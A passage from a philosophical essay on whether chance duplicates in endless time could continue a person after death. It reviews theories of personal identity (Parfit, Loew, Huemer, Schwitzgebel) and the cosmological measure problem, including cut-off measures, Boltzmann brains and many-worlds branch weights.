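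Jenkins, in *Time and Personal Identity in Nietzsche's Theory of Eternal Recurrence* (2012), finds a similar difficulty in Nietzsche. If time is a straight line, the person who lives your life again lives it at a different time, and so may not be you, even if the resemblance is perfect. If time is a circle, that person lives at the same time as you and can be you. But then, if you asked Nietzsche's demon when your life would recur, the demon would have to say that it was happening now.

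The probabilistic argument cannot use the Stoic principle. Its duplicates match you only within some tolerance and live at other times, so they do not share all your features. The argument therefore needs some basis other than exact sameness for counting them as you.

### Replay and continuation

Algon's post describes two ways of living again, a replay from birth and a continuation from your last moments. Only the continuation requires a theory of identity that links the later duplicate to your state at death.

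The Stoics' and Nietzsche's versions of living again require an exact repeat of your life. So does Bergström's in *Death and eternal recurrence*, which explores the idea that the afterlife is exactly the same as the life before it. He doubts that this would happen in linear time, since physics does not seem to be fully deterministic, but he regards closed time, which runs in a circle, as a realistic possibility. Some philosophers object that in closed time every event happens just once. Bergström replies that we use the word "recur" as we do because we assume that time is linear. He may be right about the word, but the life ahead of you in closed time would contain no experiences beyond those you already have in this one.

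Loew needs a duplicate to continue the original person's life, since his duplicates match people as they were shortly before death, with their brains still working. Algon needs this too, to reach the longer life described in *On immortality*. Huemer needs less than either, because he allows that a future person could be you without closely resembling you, as long as the conditions for being you can be repeated.

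If a duplicate can continue you, then one who replays your life also does so in a sense. On their thirtieth birthday, they match you as you were on yours, and they then go on to the day after. But a duplicate who matches you to the end dies at the same age you did. Only one whose body or surroundings differ slightly from yours can have the experiences you missed.

### Similarity alone

Loew begins with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in your body and destroys the body. The recording reaches Mars by radio three minutes later, and a machine there builds an exact copy out of new matter. Many people think you would wake up on Mars. If they are right, you can survive the loss of your body and brain, and a natural explanation is that your survival depends on your psychology continuing.

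Philosophers who accept this disagree about how the later psychology must be related to the earlier one. On the most permissive view, it only has to be similar. Scott Campbell argues that if the machine on Mars had produced your copy at random, without receiving any signal, you would still wake up there. He adds that such a coincidence would practically never happen. Loew points out that in endless time it almost surely does, so if similarity is enough, you survive your death.

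If similarity is enough to make someone you, it should not matter when or where that person lives. A person on a remote planet who has matched you perfectly until today would continue your life tomorrow just as well as you will. You would already have as many future lives as you have duplicates, and your death would end only one of them. Some people accept this, but doing so means giving up most of the ordinary idea that one particular future is yours.

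### A cause that reaches the distant future

Most theories of this kind also require your present psychology to cause the later one. The least demanding allows any causal link, however strange. It might seem that no such link could exist, because every visible trace of you will have disappeared long before a duplicate forms. Loew argues that the link almost certainly does exist for some duplicates:

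1. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first.
2. To find out whether it would have happened, take the actual state of the world, change it just enough to remove the first event, and let the laws of physics run forward.
3. Mental states depend on physical ones. If you had not seen a white light just before your death, the physical state of the world would therefore have been slightly different.
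4. If the laws are deterministic in both directions of time, two different states never become the same. The world would still be slightly different just before your duplicate formed.
5. A fluctuation that builds a person is extremely sensitive to its starting state. Almost any change would leave the particles in equilibrium, and the duplicate would not form.

So without the white light, there would have been no duplicate to remember it. The same reasoning applies to each of your other mental states. It could fail for a particular duplicate, but among endlessly many, there is almost surely one whose mental states were all partly caused by yours. Loew thinks the argument could be adapted to laws that involve chance, though this would be more complicated.

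The position of the cup on your desk is also a cause of the duplicate, by the same argument. Loew accepts this, since events have far more causes than anyone would mention in explaining them. Schwitzgebel agrees that influence spreads this widely. He argues that if you raise your hand, the disturbed air and light will eventually lead some scientist in a future galaxy to win a prize, though he calls this causation only in a weak sense.

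The argument does not cover duplicates that you have no effect on. The duplicates in infinite space are too far away for light from your life to reach them before they form, so nothing you do can affect them. Schwitzgebel also imagines a universe that collapses and restarts in exactly the same way regardless of what anyone did before. Duplicates in the new universe would live after you, but you would not help cause them.

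Even where the causal link exists, it does not distinguish your duplicates from other people. Your seeing a white light is equally a cause of a later person just like you except for remembering a green one, and of later duplicates of your neighbour. Only resemblance makes one of these people your duplicate. Anyone who denied that similarity alone is enough for survival, because that would leave survival to coincidence, should therefore reject this theory too, at least for duplicates that form by chance.

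### Whether the link is reliable

A stricter theory requires the causal link between you and the later person to be reliable, meaning that it would still hold if circumstances were slightly different. The link must also follow a general pattern, so that different memories in you would have caused correspondingly different memories in the later person. Loew admits that chance duplicates seem to fail both requirements, because any small change would have prevented a given duplicate from forming.

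Loew answers with a variation on Parfit's transporter. The machine still scans you and sends the recording, but where and when the copy appears depends on your exact mental state and surroundings. As things are, your copy appears on Mars five minutes later. If the air pressure had been slightly higher, it would have appeared on Venus at a different time. If you had grown up in China, a copy with memories of China would have appeared somewhere else. The machine reliably produces a copy with your memories, though not any particular copy. Loew thinks you would survive this journey, and that fluctuations work in the same way. If circumstances had been different, other duplicates of you would have formed, and your mental states would have caused theirs.

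But people with exactly your memories would form by chance even if you had never lived, so your mental states make no difference to whether such people ever exist. Loew considers this objection. He imagines that the transporter makes one copy of you and that another will form by chance in the distant future, whether or not you step into the machine. The extra copy does not stop the transporter from working, so he concludes that counterparts who would have existed anyway are irrelevant.

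He is right about the transporter, but only because one of the two copies comes from the scan. Suppose you choose a three-digit code, such as 417, and give it to a machine that sends it to an unpredictable planet. Someone on that planet receives 417, and would have received 418 if you had chosen that. Now suppose you tell nobody your code, and a different machine draws a three-digit code at random every day forever. Your choice might change tomorrow's draw by disturbing the air, but each later draw has a one in a thousand chance of being 417 whatever you chose. With probability one, 417 will come up infinitely often, but so will the other 999 codes, so nobody could learn yours from the draws.

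Fluctuations are like the random draws. They produce people with your memories, people with slightly different memories and people who resemble nobody who ever lived, and what you remember does not affect how often each kind appears. Loew can still say that his condition holds, since in any circumstances your mental states would cause matching ones in somebody. But they would cause mismatched ones just as reliably. In the ordinary cases that make a causal theory attractive, such as remembering a conversation or recording a song, the later thing matches the earlier one because it carries information about the earlier one. A duplicate that carries no information about you is not a continuation of you, unless similarity alone is enough.

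### If survival of death is possible at all

The strictest theory that Loew discusses is the philosopher Peter Unger's. It holds that you survive only if roughly the same causes as in everyday life carry your core psychology forward, which requires at least that your brain goes on existing. So you do not survive Parfit's transporter or live on as a chance duplicate. Loew replies that nobody could survive death on this view, because death is the irreversible end of all brain function. The theories that rule out his duplicates therefore rule out surviving death in any form. He concludes that if survival of death is possible at all, it almost surely happens.

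That does not follow, because his four theories are not the only ones. Suppose that survival requires a cause that carries information about you, whether or not it is the usual cause. Then you would survive your death if engineers recorded your brain before you died and built a new one from the recording a century later, but a brain that formed by chance would not be you. On this theory, you could survive death, but endless time would not help bring that about.

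Religious views provide other exceptions. Huemer lists three ways in which a person might live again: an immaterial soul could survive in another realm, something could reanimate the old body, or the person could live in a new body in the physical world. Loew's duplicates are relevant only to the third. If you are a soul, you might survive without a body, while a chance copy of your body might have a different soul or none. As an example of the second, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen once suggested that God might secretly remove and preserve each corpse, leaving a replica to decay. Loew could say that a person whose own brain starts working again was never dead by his definition, since the loss of function was not irreversible. But that would only change what we call the event, which would not matter to someone who hopes to live again.

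These possibilities may all be false, but they show that one can believe surviving death is possible without accepting that it happens by chance. Loew's conclusion also depends on physics that may be wrong, since a vacuum that settles completely would produce no duplicates.

### Organisms, memories and several successors

Some philosophers, including Eric Olson, think you are a living organism and your psychology does not make you the same from one day to the next. Loew replies that the same choice arises for organisms. If only the normal biological causes can keep an organism in existence, surviving death is impossible. If similarity or an unusual cause is enough, a duplicate with all your biological functions would be you. But people who think we are organisms usually do so because they believe a continuous life process holds a body together, so they have little reason to accept the second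 option.

Another objection concerns what the duplicate's thoughts are about. Your memory of Paris is about Paris partly because you went there. A duplicate who formed by chance never went, so its similar mental image may not be a memory of Paris, and its psychology may not be yours. Loew answers that many philosophers think at least part of a thought's content depends only on the thinker's present state. This is a reasonable reply, because the duplicate would feel and behave as you do. He also argues that the duplicate's thoughts might inherit their reference from yours. If an Egyptian slave carves the words "Ramses oppressor" into a vase, and someone finds it thousands of years later, the finder's belief is about the same Ramses, however unlikely the vase's journey. But the finder is connected to the slave by the words on the vase, and no such trace connects you to a chance duplicate.

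Another difficulty is that two duplicates might exist at once. Each would have an equally good claim to be you, so choosing one would be arbitrary. But they cannot both be you, because they are two people. Loew prefers Parfit's answer, that you can survive as both without being identical to either. He also offers an answer from the philosopher David Lewis, who treats a person as something stretched out in time, like a road. Two people can share one body before they separate, just as two roads can share the same tarmac before they fork. With endlessly many duplicates, however, Lewis's approach implies that infinitely many people are sharing your body now.

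Loew's article came out in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2017. Citation databases list at most two later works that cite it, and nobody appears to have published a reply.

### The case that the duplicate is someone else

Schwitzgebel first considers a duplicate who is alive at the same time as you. If an exact copy of you appeared on a distant planet today, you would still be here, and few philosophers would say that you were also there. He thinks we should treat a copy in the distant future the same way. You can expect someone very much like you to have experiences like yours, but that is different from expecting to have them yourself.

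The two cases differ because you are no longer alive when the later copy forms, so nobody competes with it to be you. But whether the copy is you should depend on how it is related to you. It would be strange if a person on a distant planet, who was not you this morning, became you this afternoon because you had died on Earth. Schwitzgebel believes that almost everything causes almost everything, but this does not commit him to Loew's view. He says that the duplicate has no *special* causal connection with you, and a connection is not special if every cup and photon shares it.

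He also doubts that a better connection would settle the matter. In a blog post, *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015), he imagines someone who lives forever and either repeats the same things without remembering them or changes beyond recognition. He asks why you should care about that being's future more than a stranger's, even if an unbroken chain of causes leads back to you.

Several commenters on *On immortality* also rejected premise D. One said the transporter could equally be a machine that destroys one person and creates another, and asked Algon what would happen if it left the original alive or got stuck and kept producing copies. Another allowed that an exact copy might be the same person in some sense, but said the death of either would still be a tragedy. A third, whose friend had recently died of lung cancer, found no comfort in copies because they could not undo her friend's death.

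Algon's answer about the stuck machine raises a problem for the original post. Algon defines a person as a structure that extends through space and time. Copies in different places soon have different experiences, so Algon counts them as different people. Two copies are the same person, Algon says, only if their experiences match for the rest of their lives. By this definition, you could live the same life again, but a duplicate who recovered from the illness that killed you would be someone else, because their experiences would differ from yours.

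Another commenter used a thought experiment to question whether copies are separate people. Suppose a wizard makes your neurons twice as thick, and a collision with a trolley will reverse the spell. The collision does not seem to kill anyone. Now suppose the wizard instead replaces each neuron with two that work in parallel, then moves the two sets into separate brains. It is hard to say at what point the collision would start to kill someone. This is a reason to doubt that there is always a sharp answer to whether copies are separate people, but it does not show that a copy with no connection to you is you.

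### If identity is not what matters

Parfit thought people worry too much about identity. Suppose surgeons could put each half of your brain into a different body, and both of the people who woke up had your memories and character. If only one operation had succeeded, you would presumably have survived, and it is hard to see how a second success could be as bad as death. But you cannot be identical to two people, so identity is lost even though everything you had reason to want remains. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, whatever its cause.

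If Parfit was right, the argument could still be useful even if premise D is false, because a duplicate could give you what matters in survival without being you. But the argument would then promise something different from what people who hope for a later life usually want. They want a deeper fact, beyond physical and psychological connections, that makes a future experience theirs. Parfit denied that any such fact exists, even when someone survives from one day to the next.

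One LessWrong commenter went further and said that identity over time is a choice, whether you feel solidarity with yourself tomorrow or with a parakeet that lived 3,000 years ago. You can to some extent choose whom to care about. But if there is a fact about whether you will have more experiences after your death, your choice can't change it, and if there is no such fact, your choice still doesn't create the later life that premise D describes.

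Another view is that you are a state of mind rather than a particular body. *Law without law* (2017) imagines a man called Bob who lives on a planet in a universe that also contains about 10^90 Boltzmann brains in exactly his state. It proposes that "I" refers to the state, so in a sense Bob is both the man on the planet and every one of the brains. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) likewise rejects the assumption that you are one of the physical copies and just don't know which. On this view, you do not need to travel from one body to another. But the copies stop sharing a state as soon as they have different experiences, so you would still want to know which experience to expect next.

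*Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) treats single moments of experience, rather than identity over time, as fundamental. It concludes that a traveller would have nothing to fear from the transporter, but it opposes the related argument for immortality named in its title. Giving up strict identity makes duplicates easier to accept, but does not by itself guarantee a later life worth expecting.

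### A person in separate pieces

Huemer considers the objection that physical things cannot come back after they are destroyed. If the *Mona Lisa* burned and someone later made an identical painting, even out of the same atoms, it would be a copy, and selling it as the original would be fraud. If people are physical things, a later duplicate of you should also be a copy.

Huemer replies that an object can have gaps. A suit's trousers may be in your wardrobe while its jacket is at the cleaner's, and nobody thinks the suit needs an immaterial part to hold it together. A person might be scattered in time as the suit is in space, with lives in widely separated periods. Huemer claims only that this view of people is compatible with a purely physical world, not that it is correct.

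He does show that, but a suit is one thing because someone made the jacket and trousers to be worn together. We could also treat your life and Napoleon's as two parts of one scattered object, but that wouldn't mean you fought at Waterloo. Anyone who thinks a person can be scattered has to explain what makes two lives belong to the same person, and for chance duplicates the obvious candidate is again similarity.

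Huemer suggests that you might be whoever has certain repeatable characteristics, provided that only one person has them. In an infinite universe full of duplicates, other people would have those characteristics even now, so by this account you would not be yourself. Huemer would have to drop the condition that only one person has them and explain how several people at the same time can all be you.

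The existence of souls would not necessarily rule out a return either. Huemer points out that your soul might enter a body whenever certain physical conditions occur, and so could enter another one later. But it might be able to enter only one body ever. He separately argues that your being alive now favours theories on which people can return.

The table compares how these theories apply to Parfit's transporter and to a duplicate of your last moments that forms by chance after your death.

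| Theory | What makes a later person you | Transporter | Chance duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken recollection (Lucretius) | Memory without a break in life | Probably not | No |
| Exact sameness (Stoics) | Sharing every feature | Probably not | No, since it matches only approximately |
| Similarity alone (Campbell) | A matching psychology | Yes | Yes |
| Any causal link | A matching psychology that yours helped to cause | Yes | Yes, if your life affected its formation |
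| Reliable link, as Loew defines it | Your psychology would cause a match in any circumstances | Yes | Yes |
| Link that carries information | The match depends on what you were like | Yes | No |
| Normal causes (Unger) | Roughly the everyday process, including a surviving brain | No | No |
| Organism (Olson) | The same continuous biological life | No | No |
| Soul | The same soul | Depends on where the soul goes | Depends on where the soul goes |
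| Scattered person (Huemer) | Meeting certain repeatable conditions | Yes, if the copy meets them | Yes, if the duplicate meets them |
| Continuity matters, identity does not (Parfit) | Identity is not needed for what matters | You keep what matters | You keep what matters, if any cause is enough |
| State of mind (*Law without law*) | Being in the same state | Yes | Yes, along with every other copy |

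## What to expect if there are infinitely many copies of you

Suppose that duplicates of you will keep forming forever, and that each of them would be you. You can know that they exist, and that some of them live for decades, without comparing them with one another. If the chances of a given kind of duplicate forming meet the conditions for premise A, duplicates of that kind appear infinitely often with probability one. The measure problem affects step E rather than this result, because what you should expect to experience depends on how likely you are to be one duplicate rather than another.

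Some of the duplicates who match you as you were at the end of your life form on a planet with air, in a body that can recover, and live for years (long continuations). Others form alone in empty space and vanish within seconds (brief continuations). If there were three long continuations and one brief one, and you had no reason to favour any of them, you could give each a credence of 1/4 and be 75 per cent confident of a long one. But if there are infinitely many duplicates, you can't divide your credence equally among them.

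You can't have the same probability of being each of infinitely many duplicates. Suppose that probability is one in a million. The first two million duplicates then have a total probability of 2, but no probability can exceed 1. Any other probability above zero also gives a total above 1 once you count enough duplicates. If the probability is zero, the total is zero, yet you are supposed to be certain of being one of them. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, therefore says that predictions in an infinite universe need a measure instead of equal probabilities.

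The proportion of your duplicates who have long continuations depends on the order in which you count them. If you list them as long, brief, long, brief and so on, the proportion settles at 1/2. If you list them as long, long, brief, long, long, brief, it settles at 2/3. The second list takes long continuations twice as fast as brief ones, but neither kind ever runs out, so every duplicate has a place on both lists. Guth makes the same point with odd and even numbers in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. Other patterns can give any proportion between 0 and 1.

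If all your duplicates form in the same region, one after another, the natural way to list them is in the order they form. That list may give a definite proportion, although you would still have to assume that you are equally likely to be any duplicate on a long stretch of it. But duplicates in regions that light can't travel between have no single order in time, so different ways of comparing their clocks produce different lists.

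### Cutting infinity short

Cosmologists face the same problem when they test eternal inflation, the theory that inflation never stops everywhere and keeps producing new "pocket universes" like ours. Every possible observation then occurs infinitely often, so without a measure, cosmologists can't use the theory to predict which observations are likely. Most proposed measures use a cut-off. Cosmologists count the events in a finite part of this multiverse, work out the proportions, and usually then let that part grow without limit.

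The simplest cut-off uses proper time, the time shown by clocks that drift freely from a common starting surface. This cut-off leads to what Guth calls the youngness paradox. *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* illustrates the paradox with a model in which the number of new pocket universes doubles at each step. Whenever you stop the count, about half of the universes have just formed, and only about one in a thousand is ten or more steps old.

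Real inflation would be far more extreme. Guth estimates that the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of e^(10^37) every second. Universes just old enough for a civilisation like ours would outnumber those one second older by the same factor. Almost certainly, then, no civilisation in our visible universe would be even a second ahead of us. Guth takes this as a sign that the measure is wrong. Freivogel (2011) adds in *Making predictions in the multiverse* that, under the proper-time measure, we would be extremely unlikely to live as late as 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang.

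A second cut-off measures time by the scale factor, which tracks how much space has expanded. One unit of time passes whenever distances grow by a factor of about 2.7. Fast inflation therefore takes up more units, which removes the extreme bias towards young universes. But space inside a galaxy is not expanding, so time measured this way is not clearly defined there. Freivogel objects that the predictions then depend on the details of how matter moves around our own galaxy.

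The causal patch cut-off follows one path through the multiverse and counts only events that could send a signal to some point on it. Freivogel describes a similar cut-off, the causal diamond, which counts only what can exchange signals with the path. A path of finite length gives a finite count, but the result depends on where the path starts, and the rule has to exclude paths that go on forever. Freivogel finds that the scale factor and causal patch cut-offs tend to predict a negative cosmological constant, while ours appears to be positive.

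Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, still describes the measure problem as unsolved. Physicists disagree about how much the choice of measure matters. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports that most approaches lead to similar conclusions, while *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) reports that the approaches' predictions vary widely. Agreement about the early universe would not settle which continuation you should expect, because long and brief continuations can form at very different times and places, which a cut-off treats differently.

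Another possibility is that eternal inflation never happens. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) argues that the usual case for it is based on mistaking quantum uncertainty for real random change. Without real randomness, the problem seems to disappear. But theories in which quantum states collapse spontaneously do include real randomness, so eternal inflation could still happen under them. Even without eternal inflation, anyone who expects endless duplicates from some other process still faces the measure problem.

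### Whether a cut-off means that time will end

Suppose the number of births in a town doubles every hour and everyone lives for exactly one hour. Whenever you stop counting, about half of all the people ever born were born in the last hour, so your count includes their births but not their deaths. Counting for longer doesn't lower that proportion, because births keep doubling.

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010), in *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end*, show that in eternal inflation, too, the cut-off interrupts a fixed proportion of lives, however late it comes. If probabilities are proportions within the cut-off, they argue, you have a real chance of reaching it, and time would end for you there. With the causal-patch cut-off, the expected time left is 5.3 billion years, with an even chance that time ends within 3.7 billion years. With the scale-factor cut-off, these figures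 are 5 billion and 3.3 billion. With the proper-time cut-off, time would almost certainly end within the next second, so our continued existence refutes that cut-off.

An end of time would remove the endless future that the argument for living again requires. But the result that time will end rests on three assumptions that are easier to doubt than the continuation of time: that inflation is eternal, that a purely geometric cut-off defines probabilities, and that probabilities are proportions of events within that cut-off. In *Frequentism and the end of time*, Schwarz rejects the simple version of the third assumption. Suppose a morning follows every evening, and you count evenings and mornings over a stretch that ends at night. You would count more evenings than mornings, but that would give you no reason to fear that tomorrow won't come.

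Bousso and colleagues reply that there are no definite proportions without the cut-off, so it determines what can happen rather than just taking a sample. Guth and Vanchurin (2011) disagree in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*. They argue that the laws of physics can define an endless multiverse, just as the rule "add one" defines all the whole numbers without a largest number, and that the cut-off is only a method of counting within it. Their view is better because choosing how to count events doesn't change which events occur.

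However, their view has a strange consequence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and puts you to sleep for one hour if it lands heads or ten hours if it lands tails. Copies of this experiment are starting all over the multiverse, and the number of new ones doubles every hour. Whatever time you count up to, people who have woken from the short sleep outnumber those who have woken from the long one by 512 (2⁹) to one. Before you fall asleep, your credence in heads is 1/2. When you wake, it should apparently be 512/513, even though you always knew you would wake and you have learned nothing about the coin.

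Bousso and colleagues explain the change by saying that most of the long sleepers reach the end of time and never wake, so waking gives you new information. Guth and Vanchurin keep time endless and accept what they call time-delay bias, in which outcomes reported sooner count for more. Under this bias, a duplicate that forms after 10^(10^69) years would count for almost nothing compared with a recovery in hospital tomorrow.

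Olum objects that such shifts make it impossible to plan. Suppose only one of your two doors is unlocked. You are 99 per cent confident that it is the front door, but you know that in ten seconds you will be 99 per cent confident that it is the back door, even though neither door will change. If a tiger appears and you need ten seconds to reach either door, it is unclear which way to run.

Olum also proves that the trouble can arise without cut-offs. Suppose a machine creates three people every hour, forever, and puts each group of three in an apartment together. One of the three has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards. They all know this, but nobody has looked at their card, so each should have a credence of 1/3 that theirs is blue. The machine then moves everyone into pairs, each with one blue card and one red. The two red-card holders from the first hour join the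 blue-card holders from the first and second hours, the two from the second hour join those from the third and fourth, and so on. Because the supply of people is endless, everyone gets a partner.

The two people in each pair know that exactly one of them has a blue card, so each should now have a credence of 1/2 that it's theirs. But they have learned nothing new, because everyone knew in advance that they would be paired this way. Under any measure, therefore, either the probabilities must change for no reason or two people with the same information must be assigned incompatible probabilities. With a finite number of people, this pairing would be impossible because some red-card holders would be left without partners.

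### Weights that need no cut-off

One way to treat infinitely many duplicates equally is to relax ordinary probability theory's requirement that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases add up to the probability of the whole. Finitely additive probabilities have to add up this way only for finitely many cases. Each duplicate can then have probability zero, while all the long continuations together have probability 1/2.

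But the same rules would allow 2/3, or any other figure. They also allow you to know in advance that evidence will change your mind. Suppose your credence in a long continuation is 1/2, and someone sorts all the duplicates into groups of three, each with two who have long continuations and one who has a brief one. If you learn which group you are in, your credence should become 2/3, whichever group it is. Olum's proof applies here too, since it never adds more than a few probabilities at a time.

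Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, concludes that no probabilities apply. He compares the pocket universes to an infinite lottery in which every ticket has the same chance. Renumbering the tickets shouldn't change the chance of any set of them. Parker (2020), in *Comparative infinite lottery logic*, explains that any two infinite sets then have the same chance, provided that each leaves out infinitely many tickets. So the long continuations have the same chance as the brief ones, and also the same chance as half of the brief ones. These chances therefore don't add up as probabilities do.

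Norton's view still allows some predictions. If only finitely many of your duplicates had long lives and infinitely many had brief ones, the chance of a long life would differ from the chance of a brief one. But if there are infinitely many of both, his logic gives you no reason to expect one more than the other. Parker objects that the negative results depend on how Norton treats chance. One alternative is to compare sets without giving them values. A long continuation is then less likely than one that is either long or brief, because the first set is only part of the second. This method still can't tell you whether a long continuation is more likely than a brief one, since neither set contains the other.

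Another approach is to give your duplicates unequal weights. For example, duplicates 1, 2, 3 and so on could get weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one. The philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius treat a cosmological measure as a choice of self-locating priors, the credences about your own location that you hold before you consider your evidence. In *Lessons from the Void*, Saad lists them among the philosophers who question the usual assumptions about such beliefs. Unequal weights make infinite universes mathematically manageable, but giving one duplicate twice the weight of the next still needs a justification.

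UDASSA (universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption) offers a justification based on simplicity. It weights each observer by the length of the shortest computer program that picks out that observer's experience, and each extra binary digit in the program halves the weight. Singling out one of a million duplicates takes about 20 extra digits, so each duplicate gets about a millionth of the weight of one easily described observer, and all million together get about as much weight as that one observer.

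If a duplicate forms by chance only once in 10^(10^69) years, giving its date takes about 10^69 digits. Later duplicates are more numerous, but their dates take more digits, so their combined weight is still tiny compared with that of your present life. The main problem with UDASSA is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nothing in physics determines which language to use. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of digits, but a change of only ten digits makes one continuation about a thousand times more or less likely than another.

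### Why most chance duplicates would be brief

If later duplicates form by random fluctuation in a nearly empty universe, and you rank them by how often they form, the prospects for a long life are extremely poor. In Freivogel's formula, the rate of such fluctuations falls exponentially with their mass. At the temperature of our future horizon, each extra kilogram makes a fluctuation rarer by a factor of about 10^(10^69). A person in a sealed cabin with a tonne of air, food and equipment still would not live long, and would be rarer by a factor of about 10^(10^72) than a lone brain, which weighs less than a kilogram and a half.

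Freivogel estimates that the Earth in its present state would take about e^(10^92) times ten billion years to appear by chance. Lone brains, called Boltzmann brains, would form an enormous number of times before then. Nearly all the chance duplicates who match your last moments would therefore be Boltzmann brains. They would have your memories but no lungs or air, and would live only an instant. Counting the duplicates in the order they appear gives you a definite probability of a long continuation, which is almost zero.

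If similarity alone makes a duplicate you, your life might not end after one brief continuation. Another brain could form elsewhere in the state the first one reached just before it vanished, and a third could follow the second. Your further life would then consist of moments scattered across time. But most brains that match a dying brain in empty space would also be dying brains in empty space. At each step, some brains would find themselves in a hospital bed, but they would be as rare as at the first.

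A long life would be more likely if later duplicates came from new universes that begin with their own Big Bang and form stars and planets. Whether these duplicates would outnumber the lone brains depends on how often such universes form and on the measure used to compare the two groups. Measures that count whole pocket universes never cut off anyone's life, but Olum points out that they also include each universe's endless, empty future. Infinitely many lone brains form there, while a given amount of matter produces only finitely many ordinary people.

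*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) questions the counting behind these comparisons. In the usual argument, each set of states has a fixed size, and lone brains come out as more likely because more states contain them. The paper proposes that, roughly speaking, a change in the overall scale of the universe is not a real change. If so, there is no good reason to keep the sizes fixed, and brains are more likely to occur where gravity has already formed stars and planets. This would help explain why we find ourselves on a planet, but it would not mean that new planets form in an empty future.

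### When a theory undermines its own evidence

Maggiani objected that a theory undermines its own evidence if it implies that most observers like us are Boltzmann brains. *Realism about the external world* (2026) summarises the physicist Sean Carroll's version of this argument. If the universe lasts much longer than 10^(10^66) years and undergoes random fluctuations that can create conscious observers, then over all time, brains created this way with experiences like yours would vastly outnumber people on planets. If you are equally likely to be any of these observers, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

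You would then have no reason to trust the physics that led you to this conclusion. Carroll calls a theory with this result cognitively unstable and thinks we should reject it. Anyone who expects to live again through random fluctuations needs the universe to meet both of his conditions, and relies on astronomy to show that it does.

For the measures Freivogel considers, ordinary people outnumber Boltzmann brains only if every kind of vacuum decays faster than it produces such brains. Decay that fast would let you trust your memories, but a vacuum would then seldom last long enough to produce one of the duplicates that were supposed to give you a later life.

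Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. He imagines that you swallow a pill and then read on the bottle that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random labels. If you knew beforehand that you could see such a label only if you had taken the drug, you can conclude that you took it. This may seem unjustified, because you can't trust the label if you have taken the drug. But you don't have to trust it, because your conclusion depends on how likely you were to have this experience under each explanation.

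Elga applies the same reasoning to the universe. If you may reasonably believe you are an ordinary person even when most observers like you are Boltzmann brains, you can accept a vast universe and trust your evidence for it. But if you must consider yourself equally likely to be any observer with your evidence, you have to compare two main explanations, that you are an ordinary person with misleading evidence in a small universe, or that you are a Boltzmann brain in a vast one.

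Random brains can have a far wider range of experiences than people do, and most of those experiences would be chaotic. Suppose your exact experiences had a chance of one in 10^100 under the first explanation and one in 10^1000 under the second. Your evidence would then favour the small universe by a factor of 10^900, even though it seems to show a vast one. Elga does not say which supposition is right, but he finds no instability under either.

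His analysis removes one objection to the idea that the universe is full of chance duplicates, but it doesn't make a long further life more likely. If you treat all observers with your evidence as equally likely to be you, you should doubt that the universe is large enough to contain the duplicates. You can drop that assumption and believe in the duplicates, but then you need another rule for deciding which of them you should expect to be.

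Saad questions a different assumption, that a brain's physical state alone determines what its owner experiences. If experience also depends on what lies outside the brain, ordinary brains could be conscious while their Boltzmann duplicates are not. The vast number of Boltzmann brains would then give you no reason to think you are one. The same problem arises for larger fluctuations that copy a person's body and nearby surroundings, so Saad sketches a more radical theory in which experience depends on the state of the whole universe.

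Someone who hopes to live again might welcome the first version of this theory, because it implies that the brief, lone brains have no experiences. The radical version implies the same about chance duplicates with bodies and rooms to live in, so fluctuations would give you no later experiences. Saad concedes that the theory has its own fine-tuning problem, since the laws that link matter to experience would have to exclude just the right systems.

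*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that a theory shouldn't be rejected for predicting many Boltzmann brains. It says that without some preference for simple explanations, you would have to conclude that you are probably a Boltzmann brain even if the universe contained none, because random experiences can continue in so many ways. With a preference for short descriptions, like the one in UDASSA, even people who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains would judge themselves to be ordinary. This preference preserves scientific reasoning, but it also gives little weight to chance duplicates that appear after your death, so it doesn't support the hope of living again.

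### Whether later copies count for less

In the discussion of *On immortality*, a commenter objected that future versions of you have less and less measure, so they "don't exist nearly as much" and matter less. Another replied that believers in many worlds have to discount worlds of low measure to stay sane, but that this doesn't make the view true. The second commenter added that deciding what matters to people is not part of physics.

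The objection could mean three things. The literal meaning is that a later duplicate is less real than you are, which nothing in ordinary physics supports. A person who forms in 10^(10^69) years would feel pain as much as you do. The second is that you should care less about such a person, which is a claim about values. The third, and the only one that bears on step E, is that you are unlikely to find yourself living that person's life.

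The last two are easy to confuse because both use weights. Suppose you cared only about the worlds in which you win a lottery. You might sensibly buy a ticket, but you should not expect to win, because your preferences don't affect the draw. Similarly, how much weight you give later duplicates in your plans does not show whether you will experience their lives.

Even if the weights do describe what to expect, a small total for experiences after death doesn't rule out a later life. Suppose all your experiences have a total weight of one, and those after your death make up only a billionth of it. An experience picked at random would almost certainly come from your present life. But if a duplicate continues you from your last ordinary moment, what you should expect next depends only on the relative weights of the possible continuations, however small their total.

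You can ignore the total in this way only if you have already shown that you will have some further experience. Dividing each continuation's weight by the total makes the weights add up to one even if none of the continuations is you. Someone who rejects premise D can accept all the weights and still expect no further experience.

### Branch weights in the many-worlds interpretation

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics also implies that you have many futures, but it comes with a measure, which is a way to weight them. Every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. Quantum theory gives each branch a number called an amplitude, and the Born rule says that the branch's weight is the square of the amplitude's size. If two branches have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, their weights are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to one. Physicists already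 use these weights to predict experiments, so there is no need to choose a cut-off or an order of counting.

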